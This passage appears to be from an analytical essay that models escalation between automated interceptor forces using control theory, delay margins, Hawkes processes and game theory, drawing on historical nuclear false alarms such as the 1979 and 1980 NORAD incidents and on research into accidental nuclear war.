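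Faria and Martynyuk's conclusion that peace is impossible beyond some reaction time, "even if both sides desire it", is too general. The threshold exists because their model delays each side's response to its own arms. If each side is late only in seeing its rival's arms, there is no threshold.

### Immediate reaction, late restraint

An automated force is perhaps most likely to have a third arrangement, in which launches are fast and recalls are slow. Its designers have every reason to shorten the time between detecting a threat and answering it, and less reason to shorten the time it takes to stand down. Recalled drones need time to turn back, and a commander may want a person to approve any reduction in the defence. With T as the restraint delay, the first side's equation is:

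x′(t) = ky(t) − ax(t − T) + g

The second side's equation has the same form. For identical sides, the shared part of a disturbance follows u′(t) = ku(t) − au(t − T). At the limit of stability, it swings steadily at some frequency ω, in radians per minute. Substituting such a swing into the equation gives two conditions, cos(ωT) = k/a and sin(ωT) = ω/a. Because the squares of a sine and a cosine add up to 1, ω must equal √(a² − k²), and the longest tolerable delay is:

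T = arccos(k/a) / √(a² − k²)

With k = 0.8 and a = 1, the threshold delay is 0.6435/0.6 = 1.07 minutes, or about 64 seconds. The opposed part of a disturbance would stay stable until the delay reached 4.2 minutes, so late restraint makes the two lines rise and fall together. At the threshold, each cycle lasts about ten and a half minutes.

Suppose a false alarm puts one extra interceptor in the air on each side. During the restraint delay T, recalls are still based on the counts from before the alarm, so no additional recalls offset the extra launches. The surplus grows at the full reaction rate of 0.8 per minute and doubles every 52 seconds. If T is 64 seconds, the surplus reaches 2.4 times its original size before the first additional recall takes effect.

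Recalling interceptors more aggressively helps only up to a point, because stronger recalls overshoot further. They continue in response to a surplus that has already gone, then almost stop when the count is low and beginning to climb again. The following table shows which restraint coefficients keep the two lines stable when both use the same coefficient.

| Restraint delay T | Restraint coefficient a must lie between |
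|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 0.8 and 15 per minute |
| 30 seconds | 0.8 and 2.7 per minute |
| 60 seconds | 0.8 and 1.1 per minute |
| 75 seconds or more | no value works |

The lower bound is always k, since restraint weaker than the reaction fails even without a delay. The upper bound falls as the delay lengthens and meets the lower one when kT = 1. This follows from the formula for T, which can be written as kT = θ/tan θ, where θ = arccos(k/a). The right-hand side is less than 1 for every a greater than k, so once kT reaches 1, no restraint that is simply proportional to a side's own numbers can stabilise the pair. At that delay, a shared disturbance grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, before restraint responds to it.

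A slower reaction makes late restraint less dangerous. If each side's view of the rival is 30 seconds old, the longest tolerable restraint delay rises from 64 seconds to about 90. Launches then lag too, so the surplus has less time to build before recalls start to counter it.

The effect of a human decision therefore depends heavily on its place in the loop. Requiring an officer to approve each launch delays the reaction, which slows a runaway and cannot cause one, whereas requiring approval for each recall delays restraint, which can cause one. South Korea's December 2010 order to act first and report afterwards moved senior officers in the riskier direction, because they could no longer delay the first reply and could only stop the firing later.

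### Phase lag and delay margin

Control engineers would analyse the late recalls in terms of phase. They treat a disturbance as a mixture of swings at different frequencies and work out how the loop affects each one. A pure delay shifts a swing in time without changing its size, and the phase lag is that shift as a fraction of a full cycle, usually in degrees. A ten-second delay is a twelfth of a two-minute cycle, so the lag is 30 degrees. In a 20-second cycle, the same delay causes a lag of 180 degrees, and a correction that should oppose the swing reinforces it.

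Fast swings do no harm if the loop hardly responds to them. Stability depends on the lag at the crossover frequency, where a swing returns from one pass round the loop at its original size. The phase margin is the additional lag that the loop can take at this frequency before it becomes unstable. *Stability margins*, a set of course notes, gives the example of a loop with a crossover frequency of about 0.8 radians per second and a phase margin of about 45 degrees, or 0.79 radians. Dividing the phase margin in radians by the crossover frequency gives the delay margin, the added delay at which the loop becomes unstable, which here is about one second.

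The same calculation works for the interceptors if mutual launching counts as the process and recalling as the controller. Without delay, the crossover frequency is 0.6 radians per minute and the phase margin is 37 degrees, or 0.64 radians. The delay margin is therefore 0.64/0.6, or 1.07 minutes, the same limit derived from the equations.

*Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) lists the typical requirements in flight control as a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of 6 decibels. That gain margin means the strength of the control could change by a factor of two without making the aircraft unstable. The interceptor lines meet neither requirement, and their recall rate could fall by only a fifth before they became unstable. Richardson's condition, that ab must be greater than kl, marks the edge of stability and includes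 no safety margin. Raising a to 1.6 per minute would meet both requirements, with a phase margin of 60 degrees, but would shorten the delay margin from 64 seconds to 45.

Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare recommend designing a controller as if there were no delay, then checking the margin with the delay included and revising the design if the margin is too small. They suggest either reducing the controller's gain or adding phase lead. Reducing the gain lowers the crossover frequency, which makes the same delay a smaller part of a cycle. For the interceptors, that would mean weaker recalls, and a can never go below k. Phase lead could be added, for instance, by basing recalls on how fast the number of interceptors is rising as well as on the number itself. A rising count gives early notice of a high one, so this partly makes up for the delay.

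### The limits of better control

Phase lead has limits as well. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) defines the maximum delay margin of a process as the longest delay for which one fixed controller can keep the process stable at every shorter delay. It cites an earlier result that if a process has only one exponentially growing mode, with growth rate p, no linear controller can achieve a delay margin longer than 2/p.

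Without recalls, a shared disturbance of the two lines grows at the rate k, so p is 0.8 per minute and the bound on the delay is 150 seconds. Recalls proportional to a side's own numbers keep the loop stable only for delays up to 1/k, or 75 seconds, so better recall rules on both sides could at most double the tolerable delay. A controller tuned to one exactly known delay can exceed the bound, but it relies on that delay staying constant, which is unlikely for communications in a battle.

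*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), a published lecture by the Honeywell control engineer Gunter Stein, makes the more general case that unstable processes deserve caution. It starts with the example of balancing a stick on the hand. A long stick is easy to balance, but a very short one topples too fast. The growth rate of the lean is √(g/L), where g here is the acceleration of gravity and L is the stick's length. For a stick one foot long, that is nearly 6 per second. The 2/p bound then allows a total delay of up to about a third of a second, which is not much longer than a person takes to see a movement and react.

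Stein explains the difficulty with a result by the engineer Hendrik Bode: feedback that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. The two effects balance on average over all frequencies if the process is stable, but amplification is always greater if it is unstable. The controller can spread this extra amplification only over the range of frequencies where the hardware responds reliably. If the process diverges quickly relative to the width of that range, the amplification within it becomes large, and small errors can make the system fail.

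In the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, changes in pitch grew at a rate of up to 6 per second, the same rate as for the falling one-foot stick. Its hardware responded reliably up to about 40 radians per second. Several teams tried and failed to design a controller that met the military standard. Stein shows that this was impossible because the best available phase margin was about 35 degrees. The aircraft flew only because it received an exemption. Stein's rule of thumb is that control should be reliable up to a frequency at least ten times the growth rate of the instability.

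Grauer, an engineer at NASA, later checked this analysis against detailed models of the X-29. The figure of 40 was about right, but for different reasons than Stein had given, and it depended on the controller's design as well as the hardware. Grauer concludes that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits. The factor of ten is therefore a rough guide for aircraft, and an even rougher one for opposing forces.

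The X-59, a newer supersonic research aircraft, is only about half as unstable as the X-29, yet Grauer found that it was not significantly easier to control. Its body also flexes at about half the frequency, which narrows the range in which the controller can work. The instability develops more slowly, but the controller must also act more slowly, so the difficulty is much the same.

Stein's account of the Chernobyl disaster shows that a slow instability can be more dangerous than a fast one. At low power, the reactor had a positive feedback in which steam strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. From the final surge, Stein estimates a growth rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, comparable to that of an upright stick ten feet long and at most a third of the rate in the X-29. All the available control rods went in at their maximum speed, but this was "too little control authority, applied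 too slowly". The X-29's control surfaces were fast enough for its instability, and it completed 374 test flights without an accident. This difference in control does not fully explain the different outcomes, because the reactor had other faults, including safety circuits that operators could switch off.

### Growth before a person can act

If the loop gain G is above 1 and nothing automatic restrains the exchange, a person has to stop it. If a round trip takes R seconds and the person needs H seconds to notice the exchange, understand it and halt it, a disturbance goes through H/R round trips in that time and grows by a factor of G^(H/R).

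Suppose that G is 1.1, a round trip takes half a second, and the person needs 30 seconds. That allows 60 round trips, and 1.1^60 is about 300, so a single mistaken shot grows into an exchange in which each side answers with about 300 shots at a time. The table gives the growth over the same 30 seconds for other gains and round-trip times.

| Loop gain G | Round trip of 0.5 seconds | Round trip of 5 seconds | Round trip of 30 seconds |
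|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.01 | 1.8 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| 1.1 | 300 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1.44 | 3 billion | 9 | 1.44 |

If each half-second round trip has a gain of 1.44, one launch would become a thousand in less than ten seconds and three billion in 30 seconds. No force has that many interceptors, so the exchange would hit some physical limit long before then.

When round trips are short, a small change in gain makes a very large difference to the outcome. Raising the gain from 1.01 to 1.1 takes the disturbance from less than double to 300 times its original size by the time the operator steps in. Nobody is likely to know the loop gain of two hostile forces to within a tenth, since it depends partly on the enemy's software. A promise that an operator will have time to intervene is therefore unreliable if round trips take half a second, though it holds for every gain in the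 table if they take 30 seconds.

The runaway pair of interceptor lines, with k and l at 1.2 per minute, is one of the slower cases. A shared disturbance grows by only about 10 per cent in 30 seconds, which an attentive operator could comfortably handle. If the same coefficients were per second instead of per minute, the disturbance would grow 400-fold in that time.

### Does speed itself cause instability?

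The growth figures support the central argument of Scharre and other writers on flash wars, that machines may escalate faster than people can respond. The wider claim that faster forces are inherently less stable needs qualification. Faria and Martynyuk come close to the opposite view, arguing that slow responses turn a balance into fluctuations, and both views are correct because they concern different delays.

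Speeding up everything in the loop by the same factor does not change whether the loop is stable. Suppose launch and recall rates were sixty times higher and every delay sixty times shorter. The stability limits depend only on ratios of rates or on a rate multiplied by a delay, and these would stay the same. A stable pair would settle sixty times sooner, but an unstable one would also run away sixty times sooner, perhaps too soon for anyone to intervene.

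In practice some delays will not shrink. Suppose recall orders take ten seconds to have an effect because drones need that long to turn round. For the original lines, kT is then 0.8 × 1/6, or 0.13, and the pair is comfortably stable. If engineers make the launch and recall rules sixty times faster but the drones turn no faster, the loop gain is still 0.64, but kT rises to 8, far beyond the point at which proportional restraint can work at all. Here more speed does make a stable pair unstable, because orders now change much faster than recalls can take effect.

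Slowing everything down does not reliably prevent instability either. If both states required a one-minute human check on every launch and every recall, the two original lines would pass the 52-second limit and begin to swing against each other. A one-minute check on recalls alone would leave them about four seconds short of instability. A check on launches alone would leave them stable, even if it took an hour.

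## How sensing errors and false alarms feed a spiral

The two interceptor lines have so far counted each other perfectly. Real sensors make mistakes, and the effect on the loop depends on the kind of mistake. Random noise makes some counts too high and others too low, while a bias makes every count wrong in the same direction. A false alarm reports something that never happened, such as a launch, and the reply to it may provoke a real one. Only bias changes the point at which the loop runs away, but noise and false alarms cause much larger disturbances in a pair close to that point than in a pair well below it.

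### Random noise

Suppose small random errors make each side launch slightly too many interceptors at some moments and too few at others. In Richardson's equations, these errors add random fluctuations to the standing terms g and h. They do not change any coefficient, so the lines are still stable whenever kl is less than ab, and each side still has five interceptors in the air on average.

How far the lines stray from five depends on the coefficients. Noise adds variance to the shared part of the disturbance at a steady rate of s² per minute, while feedback removes it at 2(a − k) times the current variance. The two rates balance when the variance is s²/(2(a − k)). Raising k from 0.8 to 0.98 shrinks a − k from 0.2 to 0.02, so the variance becomes ten times larger. The typical swing, which is the square root of the variance, becomes about three times larger and lasts for about 50 minutes instead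 of five. If the errors come from miscounting the rival, the variance grows fifteenfold, because each side multiplies its counting errors by k before acting on them.

The opposed part of the disturbance, in which one line has too many interceptors and the other too few, has a variance proportional to 1/(a + k). This hardly changes near the limit, so almost all the visible noise there consists of both lines rising and falling together. For identical lines with independent noise of equal strength, the correlation between the two counts is exactly k/a. An observer with a long record of both counts could square that correlation to estimate the loop gain, without seeing either side's software. The estimate would be too high if a shared disturbance, such as bad weather, affected both lines at once.

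### Bias

A radar that always reports two interceptors too many adds 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, launches per minute to the standing term. If both radars do this, each side's resting level rises from 5 to 13, but the loop is as stable as before. A radar that reports 25 per cent too many interceptors instead multiplies the reaction coefficient by 1.25. If both radars do this, k and l rise from 0.8 to 1, and the loop gain rises from 0.64 to 1, which is the limit of stability. If only one side overcounts, the gain reaches that limit at an error of 56 per cent. The gain also reaches 1 if the recall software on each side misses a fifth of that side's own interceptors, because a and b then fall to 0.8.

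Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, measured a bias of this sort in six pairs of volunteers who pressed on each other's fingers. Each person rested the left index finger in a support, under a force sensor attached to a small motor. The motor began a trial by pressing on one person's finger with 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a 25-gram object. The partners then took turns pressing for three seconds. Each was told to apply the force they had just felt, and neither knew what the other had been told.

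The force grew in every pair, by an average of 38 per cent per turn and 3.2 newtons over eight turns. A round trip is two turns, so the loop gain was about 1.38², or 1.9, although the instructions called for a gain of exactly 1.

To find the cause, Shergill and colleagues tested another 12 people individually. They felt a force on one finger and tried to reproduce it. They consistently pressed too hard when pressing directly with the other hand, but were much more accurate when using a joystick that controlled the motor. Shergill and colleagues favour the explanation that the brain predicts the sensation of its own movements and subtracts part of it, so self-made force feels about half as strong as it is. Compared with the joystick, direct pressing raised the slope of the response by 49 per cent and added a fixed 0.53 newtons. In a feedback model, the steeper slope increases the gain, and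 the fixed amount is a constant term.

If both interceptor lines overcounted by 38 per cent, their gain would rise from 0.64 to 1.22 and they would run away. Designers may build such an error into software, even though it has no nervous system to cause one. Each side's own drones can report where they are, but it has to estimate how many the rival has, and guessing high feels safer than missing an attacker. Suppose each side has two radars with random errors of about 50 per cent of the true count, and its software acts on the higher reading. Neither radar is biased, but this precaution introduces a bias, because the higher reading is on average 28 per cent above the true count (assuming independent, normally distributed errors). That raises k from 0.8 to 1.03, which is enough for a runaway.

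People who supervise such systems may add their own bias. According to Scientific American's *How Conflicts Escalate*, University of Chicago researchers found that people retaliate against selfishness more than they reward generosity, even when the slight isn't real.

### False alarms and chains of replies

A false alarm is a single event, unlike noise and bias, which distort a count continuously. In November 1979, because of an operator's mistake, American bases received a message that the country was under nuclear attack. Ten fighters took off from three bases, and missile and submarine bases switched automatically to a higher alert. In 1980 a failed 46-cent computer chip produced a similar message, and crews prepared about a hundred B-52 bombers for take-off. Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, recounts both cases in *Breakthrough*, a late-1980s collection of essays by Soviet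 and Western scholars.

Bracken does not mention a Soviet counter-alert, but a rival could have detected such activity and responded. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* describes the danger that one side's precautions would prompt the other to take its own, which would seem to confirm the original false alarm.

In *Breakthrough*, Boris Raushenbakh, a Soviet specialist in control theory, gives the example of a warning system that responds to one danger sign by watching more closely, to two by starting preparations, to three and four by raising readiness, to five by attacking satellites, and to six by launching a nuclear war. On its own, the system is stable because it stands down when the signs disappear. But suppose it faces a rival with the same rules, and a rare natural event produces one sign. The first system watches more closely, and the rival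 detects this as a danger sign and responds. The first system then detects two signs and starts preparations.

Raushenbakh calls the result explosive, but whether it is depends on how many signs each step creates. If every step by one side counts as one sign for the other, the gain is 1, and both sides climb one step per round trip for as long as the natural event lasts. If the event ends while both are at step three, they stay there, each responding to the other.

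The interceptor lines don't climb a ladder. They answer single launches with single launches, at irregular moments. A Hawkes process is a standard model for events of this kind, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of others. Laub, Taimre and Pollett (2015), in *Hawkes Processes*, mention earthquake aftershocks and retaliation between gangs as applications. The rate of events at time t is:

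rate(t) = λ + sum of αe^(−β(t − s)) over all earlier events, where s is the time of each

Here λ is the rate of outside events, α is how much each event raises the event rate, and β is how quickly that increase fades. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) describes the outside events, known as immigrants, as external shocks to the system. For the lines, the outside events are patrol launches and false alarms. Every launch raises the rival's launch rate by 0.8 per minute, and the increase fades at a rate of 1 per minute as recalls take effect, so α is k and β is a.

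The branching ratio n is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. It equals α/β, which is 0.8 for the lines. Those 0.8 events trigger 0.64 more, and so on, so the mean length of a chain, including the first event, is 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n). The ratio is also the share of all events that are triggered by other events, which is why four in five interceptor launches were replies.

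| Branching ratio n | Mean length of a chain | Chains that end with the first event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

The last column uses the Hawkes process's assumption that the number of direct replies follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of no reply is e^(−n). That chance changes little as n approaches 1, while the mean chain length grows without limit. When n is just below 1, most false alarms still lead to short chains, and a few very long chains account for the high average.

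Chains also make activity uneven. Laub and colleagues give the variance of the number of events over a long period as λt/(1 − n)³. Together the two lines make about 14,400 launches a day. The daily total would typically vary by about 120 if launches were independent, but it varies by about 600 with a branching ratio n of 0.8.

For several sides, the branching ratio becomes a matrix of how many events on each side one event triggers. According to *Hawkes graphs* (2016), the matrix's spectral radius, which is the factor by which events eventually multiply from one generation to the next, must be below 1 for chains to die out. If two forces trigger only each other, this factor is the square root of the loop gain, because a round trip contains two generations. For the interceptor lines, the average chain of five launches consists of 2.78 launches by the line that starts it and 2.22 by its rival.

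The matrix also covers a force that reacts to its own launches. Suppose each launch alarms neighbouring batteries on the same side, which then make another 0.2 launches. The factor rises from 0.8 to 1, and the chains no longer die out reliably, even though neither side reacts more strongly to its enemy.

A loop above the limit can look safe for a while. In the runaway lines, k and l are 1.2. If the patrols stop, only false alarms start chains. A chain dies out if the chains from all its direct replies die out, so the probability q that it does satisfies q = e^(−1.2(1 − q)), which gives 0.69. More than two thirds of false alarms would end by themselves, and there is a 15 per cent chance that five in a row would, so a short record of harmless false alarms is weak evidence that the gain is below 1.

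### Echoes in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists have studied the same chains in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a computer tournament for this game, and a strategy called tit for tat won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

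Tit for tat works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two players using it defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, the first copies that defection a round later, and they keep taking turns defecting. The reply ratio on each side is 1, so the loop gain is 1 and the retaliation neither grows nor fades. It lasts until another mistake either ends it or leaves both players defecting at once. In the long run, each player cooperates only half the time, however rare the mistakes are.

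Generosity reduces the gain by letting some defections go unanswered. If each player forgives one defection in ten at random, the reply ratio falls to 0.9, and a mistake leads to ten defections on average, including the first. If each forgives one in three, the average is three. The runaway interceptor lines would become stable if both sides ignored more than a sixth of the other's launches, or if one side alone ignored more than 31 per cent. But an opponent who knows the rule can exploit it to make some attacks without a reply.

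A contrite player does not retaliate when punished for its own mistake. The echo then stops after one mistaken defection and one punishment, and an opponent who defects without provocation still gets a full response. Another strategy, Pavlov, switches its choice whenever its last payoff was low. After a mistake, two Pavlov players both defect for one round, which for armed forces would mean both sides shooting at once, and then both return to cooperation.

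Wu and Axelrod's *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) compared these approaches using tournaments, simulated evolution and theory. Generous tit for tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to mistakes, while contrite tit for tat restored cooperation even faster against players that had adapted.

Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, such as an unintended launch. Contrition suits these errors because a side can find out from its own records that it launched by mistake. It does not help in Altmann and Sauer's example, where a swarm mistakes sun glint for a rocket flame. That swarm classifies its own fire as retaliation, so when the other swarm fires back, it detects no mistake of its own that would call for contrition. Generosity works in both cases because it does not depend on knowing who was wrong.

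### False alarms that outlast the time to decide

In the 1980s several researchers calculated how likely a false alarm was to start a nuclear war. Their models compare the time needed to recognise an alarm as false with the time leaders have before they must launch or risk losing the ability to respond. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) presents the best known of these models. It concludes that leaders would have almost no time to decide whether to launch unless they adopted "launch on warning", which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, on less evidence than they would otherwise require. Under that policy, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

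If the time needed to clear an alarm follows an exponential distribution with mean y, the chance that the alarm outlasts a decision time w is e^(−w/y). In a chapter of *Breakthrough*, Linn Sennott, a mathematician on the team, set y at 3.5 minutes, the midpoint between a reported minimum of one minute and a known case that lasted six. For w, the *Appendix and Supplement* by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) lists best guesses from Wallace and colleagues. By these estimates, American leaders under launch on warning would have about 20 minutes if the missiles seemed to come from Soviet territory and 3.25 minutes if they seemed to come from a submarine.

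With a decision time of 20 minutes, about one alarm in 300 would still be unresolved when time ran out, compared with 40 per cent if the decision time were 3.25 minutes. In 1983 the North American air defence command, NORAD, held 255 conferences to evaluate possible threats, a rate of about 21 in a 30-day crisis. The chance of at least one outlasting the decision time would be 6 per cent if they all looked like attacks from Soviet territory, but close to 100 per cent if they all looked like submarine attacks.

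In the master's thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, US Navy lieutenant Marsh (1985) disputes that these conferences were false alarms in any serious sense, objecting that Sennott and Crissey counted routine evaluations. The number of conferences had risen from 43 in 1977, but Marsh attributes this to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. Only six cases between 1977 and 1983 went on to the next stage, and each time the sensor site reported no launch. Marsh also criticises the assumption that an unresolved alarm leads automatically to war, since people make the decision at every stage.

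In *Untrustworthy PALS*, an interview by Al Banner (1986), Wallace answered that someone with only a minute to decide follows set procedures and does no better than a computer. This is plausible for a minute but less so for 20, so the two positions differ less than they seem to.

For a model of interaction, a more important weakness is that these calculations treat false alarms as independent events that arrive at a constant rate. In Hawkes process terms, every alarm is an immigrant and n is zero. If each side's precautions set off alarms on the other side, alarms would cluster and their average rate would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − n). *Self-Activation of the World Nuclear Weapons System* (Bereanu, 1983) did connect the two sides, by treating the opposing arsenals as one system that could set itself off at random. Faster weapons, or weapons closer to their targets, could drastically raise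 the probability of this happening. Marsh's objection applies even more strongly here, because in Bereanu's model each warning system triggers the next launch automatically.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) later added a probability that leaders would choose not to launch. Its median estimate of the risk of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia was 0.9 per cent a year, with a range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. The estimate fell to 0.3 per cent if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. That distance would leave more time to clear each false alarm, though it would not prevent any.

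### Requiring confirmation

A force can also wait for a second sensor before it responds. Early-warning systems do this with satellites that detect a rocket's heat and radars that detect the missile itself. In Sennott's model, the check fails when a radar false alarm arrives before operators have cleared one from a satellite. The yearly rate of failures is the product of the two alarm rates and the clearing time. With 100 false alarms a year from each system and 3.5 minutes to clear one, a failure occurs about once in 15 years. Halving both alarm rates reduces the failure rate to about once in 60 years.

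Marsh used much the same logic and estimated that a false alarm might lead to a launch about once a year with one kind of sensor and less than once in 19,467 years with two. The gap between 15 and 19,467 years comes entirely from the inputs. Marsh assumed one serious false alarm a year and allowed 27 minutes for a second to overlap with it. Because the formula multiplies the two false-alarm rates, cutting both from 100 to 1 makes the wait 10,000 times longer.

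Both estimates assume that the sensors fail independently. If one in a hundred satellite false alarms had a cause that also produced a false radar reading, or corrupted the data from both sensors, 100 alarms a year would lead to a confirmed false alarm about once a year, and Sennott's estimate of 15 years would no longer apply. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* raises a related concern that China's interest in merging data from different sensors, and optimism there that AI can recognise false alarms, may undermine separate confirmation. A single error in a program that merges two sensors' readings can cause it to misinterpret both.

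For the interceptor lines, waiting for confirmation before a launch adds a reaction delay, which cannot destabilise a loop with a gain below 1. Waiting reduces the number of chains that start but does little to shorten them, because once the rival has replied to a false alarm, its interceptors are real and both sensors will detect them. Cutting false alarms tenfold reduces the launches they cause by as much as lowering the branching ratio from 0.98 to 0.8 would.

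Requiring two sensors to agree does lower the gain if the sensors miss things. If each sensor independently misses a tenth of the rival's interceptors, k in the runaway pair is 1.08 with one sensor and 0.97 when both must agree. The pair becomes stable, but only because each side ignores 19 per cent of the rival's interceptors.

If an attack is real, waiting to confirm it uses up time for defence. Suppose a hostile drone takes 50 seconds to reach its target and an interceptor needs 30 seconds to climb into position. The defender can then spend at most 20 seconds on confirmation before it is too late to stop the first strike. Marsh made a similar calculation for nuclear forces. Radar confirms a missile launch between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after it happens, which leaves the president 17.5 to 20.5 minutes to decide if the missiles come from Soviet territory, and 2.5 minutes or none if they come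 from a submarine near the coast.

Confirmation can still be worthwhile despite that drawback, because real attacks are rare. If one occurred every 50 years and a single sensor gave 100 false alarms a year, there would be 5,000 false alarms for each real attack. With Sennott's rate of one confirmed false alarm in 15 years, there would be about three, so even a confirmed alarm would more likely be false than real.

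The pressure to drop the requirement is greatest in a crisis, when a real attack seems more likely. Barrett and colleagues cite Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence could already point to an attack, so a false alarm from one sensor would be enough to produce high confidence. Blair also wrote that NORAD was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack.

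## Thresholds, ceilings and losses

Richardson's equations assume that every additional rival interceptor draws the same reply, whether it is the second or the two-hundredth. Real response rules are nonlinear. For example, a force may ignore a few launches, react sharply to many and then run short of launchers. NORAD is ready to act on less sensor evidence during a crisis, so its response gets steeper as the danger seems to grow. Nonlinear responses make the loop gain vary with the level of activity, so the same pair of forces can settle after a small shock but keep escalating after a large one.

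### Reciprocal fear

The economist Thomas Schelling studied such a response in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND Corporation paper that is also a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980). The paper begins with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Schelling asked whether this fear could also affect two rational players, so that a small chance of attack on each side raised the chance on the other until both were large.

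Schelling's first model gives each side a payoff of 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A side that attacks alone gains h, which is less than 1, and its victim loses h. Each side also has a known probability P of attacking against its own interest, through irrationality or by mistake. A side does better to hold back as long as its rival's P is below 1 − h. If h is 0.5, both sides wait when each side's P is 49 per cent, and both attack at once when it is 51 per cent. Each side simply picks the better of two choices in this model, so its behaviour switches at the threshold and fear doesn't build up gradually.

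The gradual build-up appears once each side has an imperfect warning system. A more sensitive system, which requires less evidence before the side retaliates, misses fewer real attacks but produces more false alarms. A side that thinks an attack has become more likely makes its system more sensitive, which raises the chance that it attacks because of a false alarm. Its rival then faces a greater danger and makes its own system more sensitive too.

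Each side's best false-alarm probability is therefore a function of the other's. When the two functions are plotted on one graph, their curves cross where neither side wants to change its setting. Schelling showed that a crossing is stable if the product of the two slopes there is less than 1. This is Richardson's condition again, with slopes at the crossing in place of fixed reply ratios. The two sides' responses to each other multiply the effect of an outside change by 1/(1 − the product of the slopes). Economists call this kind of factor a "multiplier" when spending creates further spending. If both slopes are 0.5, an outside change that initially adds one percentage point to one side's false-alarm probability eventually adds 1.33 points. If both are 0.9, it adds 5.3 points.

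In this version each side observes the rival's current setting and adjusts its own, without considering how the rival will respond. Like Richardson's equations, this assumption fits a program better than a government. Schelling also found that the equilibrium is at the same point when neither side can see the other's setting but each knows what the other's system can do.

Both sides would be better off with less sensitive systems than they have at that equilibrium. Better equipment does not always fix this, because an improvement that allows fewer false alarms at a given reliability can lead both sides to choose settings that produce more false alarms than before. If greater sensitivity makes a rival much harder to surprise, a mistaken attack on it has worse consequences, and a side may respond by making its own system less sensitive rather than more.

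### Calm, violence and a tipping point

The two curves may cross more than once, in which case the outcome depends on where the sides start and on what Schelling calls "shocks". A small change to the interceptor lines' rules illustrates this. Suppose that each line treats up to ten rival interceptors as a patrol and responds to each with the original 0.8 launches per minute, but responds to each interceptor above ten with the faster 1.2. Each line can launch at most 40 interceptors a minute, including patrols, and each interceptor still stays up for a minute on average.

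Because each interceptor stays in the air for one minute, a line's launch rate per minute equals the number it would eventually keep in the air. Plotted against the rival's number, this level follows a stretched S-curve that rises gently from 1, steepens at ten rival interceptors, and flattens once the rival has about 36. The curve crosses the diagonal, where both lines have the same number in the air, at three points, and two identical lines can be in equilibrium at any of them.

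| Interceptors on each side | Replies to one more rival interceptor | Loop gain | A small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.64 | fades |
| 15 | 1.2 | 1.44 | grows |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | fades |

The middle crossing is a tipping point. With 14 interceptors on each side, the lines drift back to five. With 16, they reach 36 after about 15 minutes and then level off at 40. A false alarm that affects only one line must launch about 20 extra interceptors at once to tip the pair. In the straight-line versions, by contrast, the lines recover from a shock of any size when k is 0.8 and grow without limit after even the smallest shock when k is 1.2.

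The bend also changes two earlier results about constant terms. Without it, doubling the patrols on both sides doubles the resting level and does not affect the loop's stability. With the bend, doubling them raises the calm level from 5 to 10 and lowers the tipping point from 15 to 10. The two levels then coincide, and one more launch sends both lines towards 40. Radars that always report two interceptors too many raise the resting level to 13 without the bend, but with the bend they remove the calm state.

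Once both lines reach 40, they stay there even if both states cancel the patrols that caused the rise, because responding to 40 rival interceptors still requires more launches than the launchers can manage. Grounding interceptors works here, although it brought no lasting relief in the straight-line runaway. If both states briefly hold their counts below 15 and then restore the original rules, the lines settle back to five.

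### Triggers and ratchets

A trigger is the extreme case of a bend, in which the response jumps at a set number. South Korea's border rule, which calls for broadcasts and then warning shots, is a series of triggers. Suppose each of two opposing interceptor lines launches 1 interceptor a minute while its rival has fewer than 10 in the air, and 20 a minute otherwise. The lines can then hold steady with both launching 1 a minute or both launching 20.

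If an engineer tested the calm pair by adding one or two interceptors to one line, the rival's launch rate wouldn't change, so the measured loop gain would be zero. But if one line jumps by 18 interceptors, both climb to 20. A jump of 17 dies away because the surplus falls below ten just before the rival's count reaches ten.

Triggers are useful because they filter out small false alarms, but they also allow the pair to approach its limit without the earlier warning signs of a rising resting level and a slower recovery.

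In a ratchet, activity rises faster than it falls. Suppose the original lines increase their numbers as quickly as before but reduce them at a fifth of the speed. The loop gain as numbers fall is still 0.64, because reaction and restraint slow by the same factor, but a shared surplus now takes 17 minutes to halve instead of 3.5. If a false alarm adds one interceptor to each line every ten minutes, the average level is 5.5 without the ratchet and 7.5 with it.

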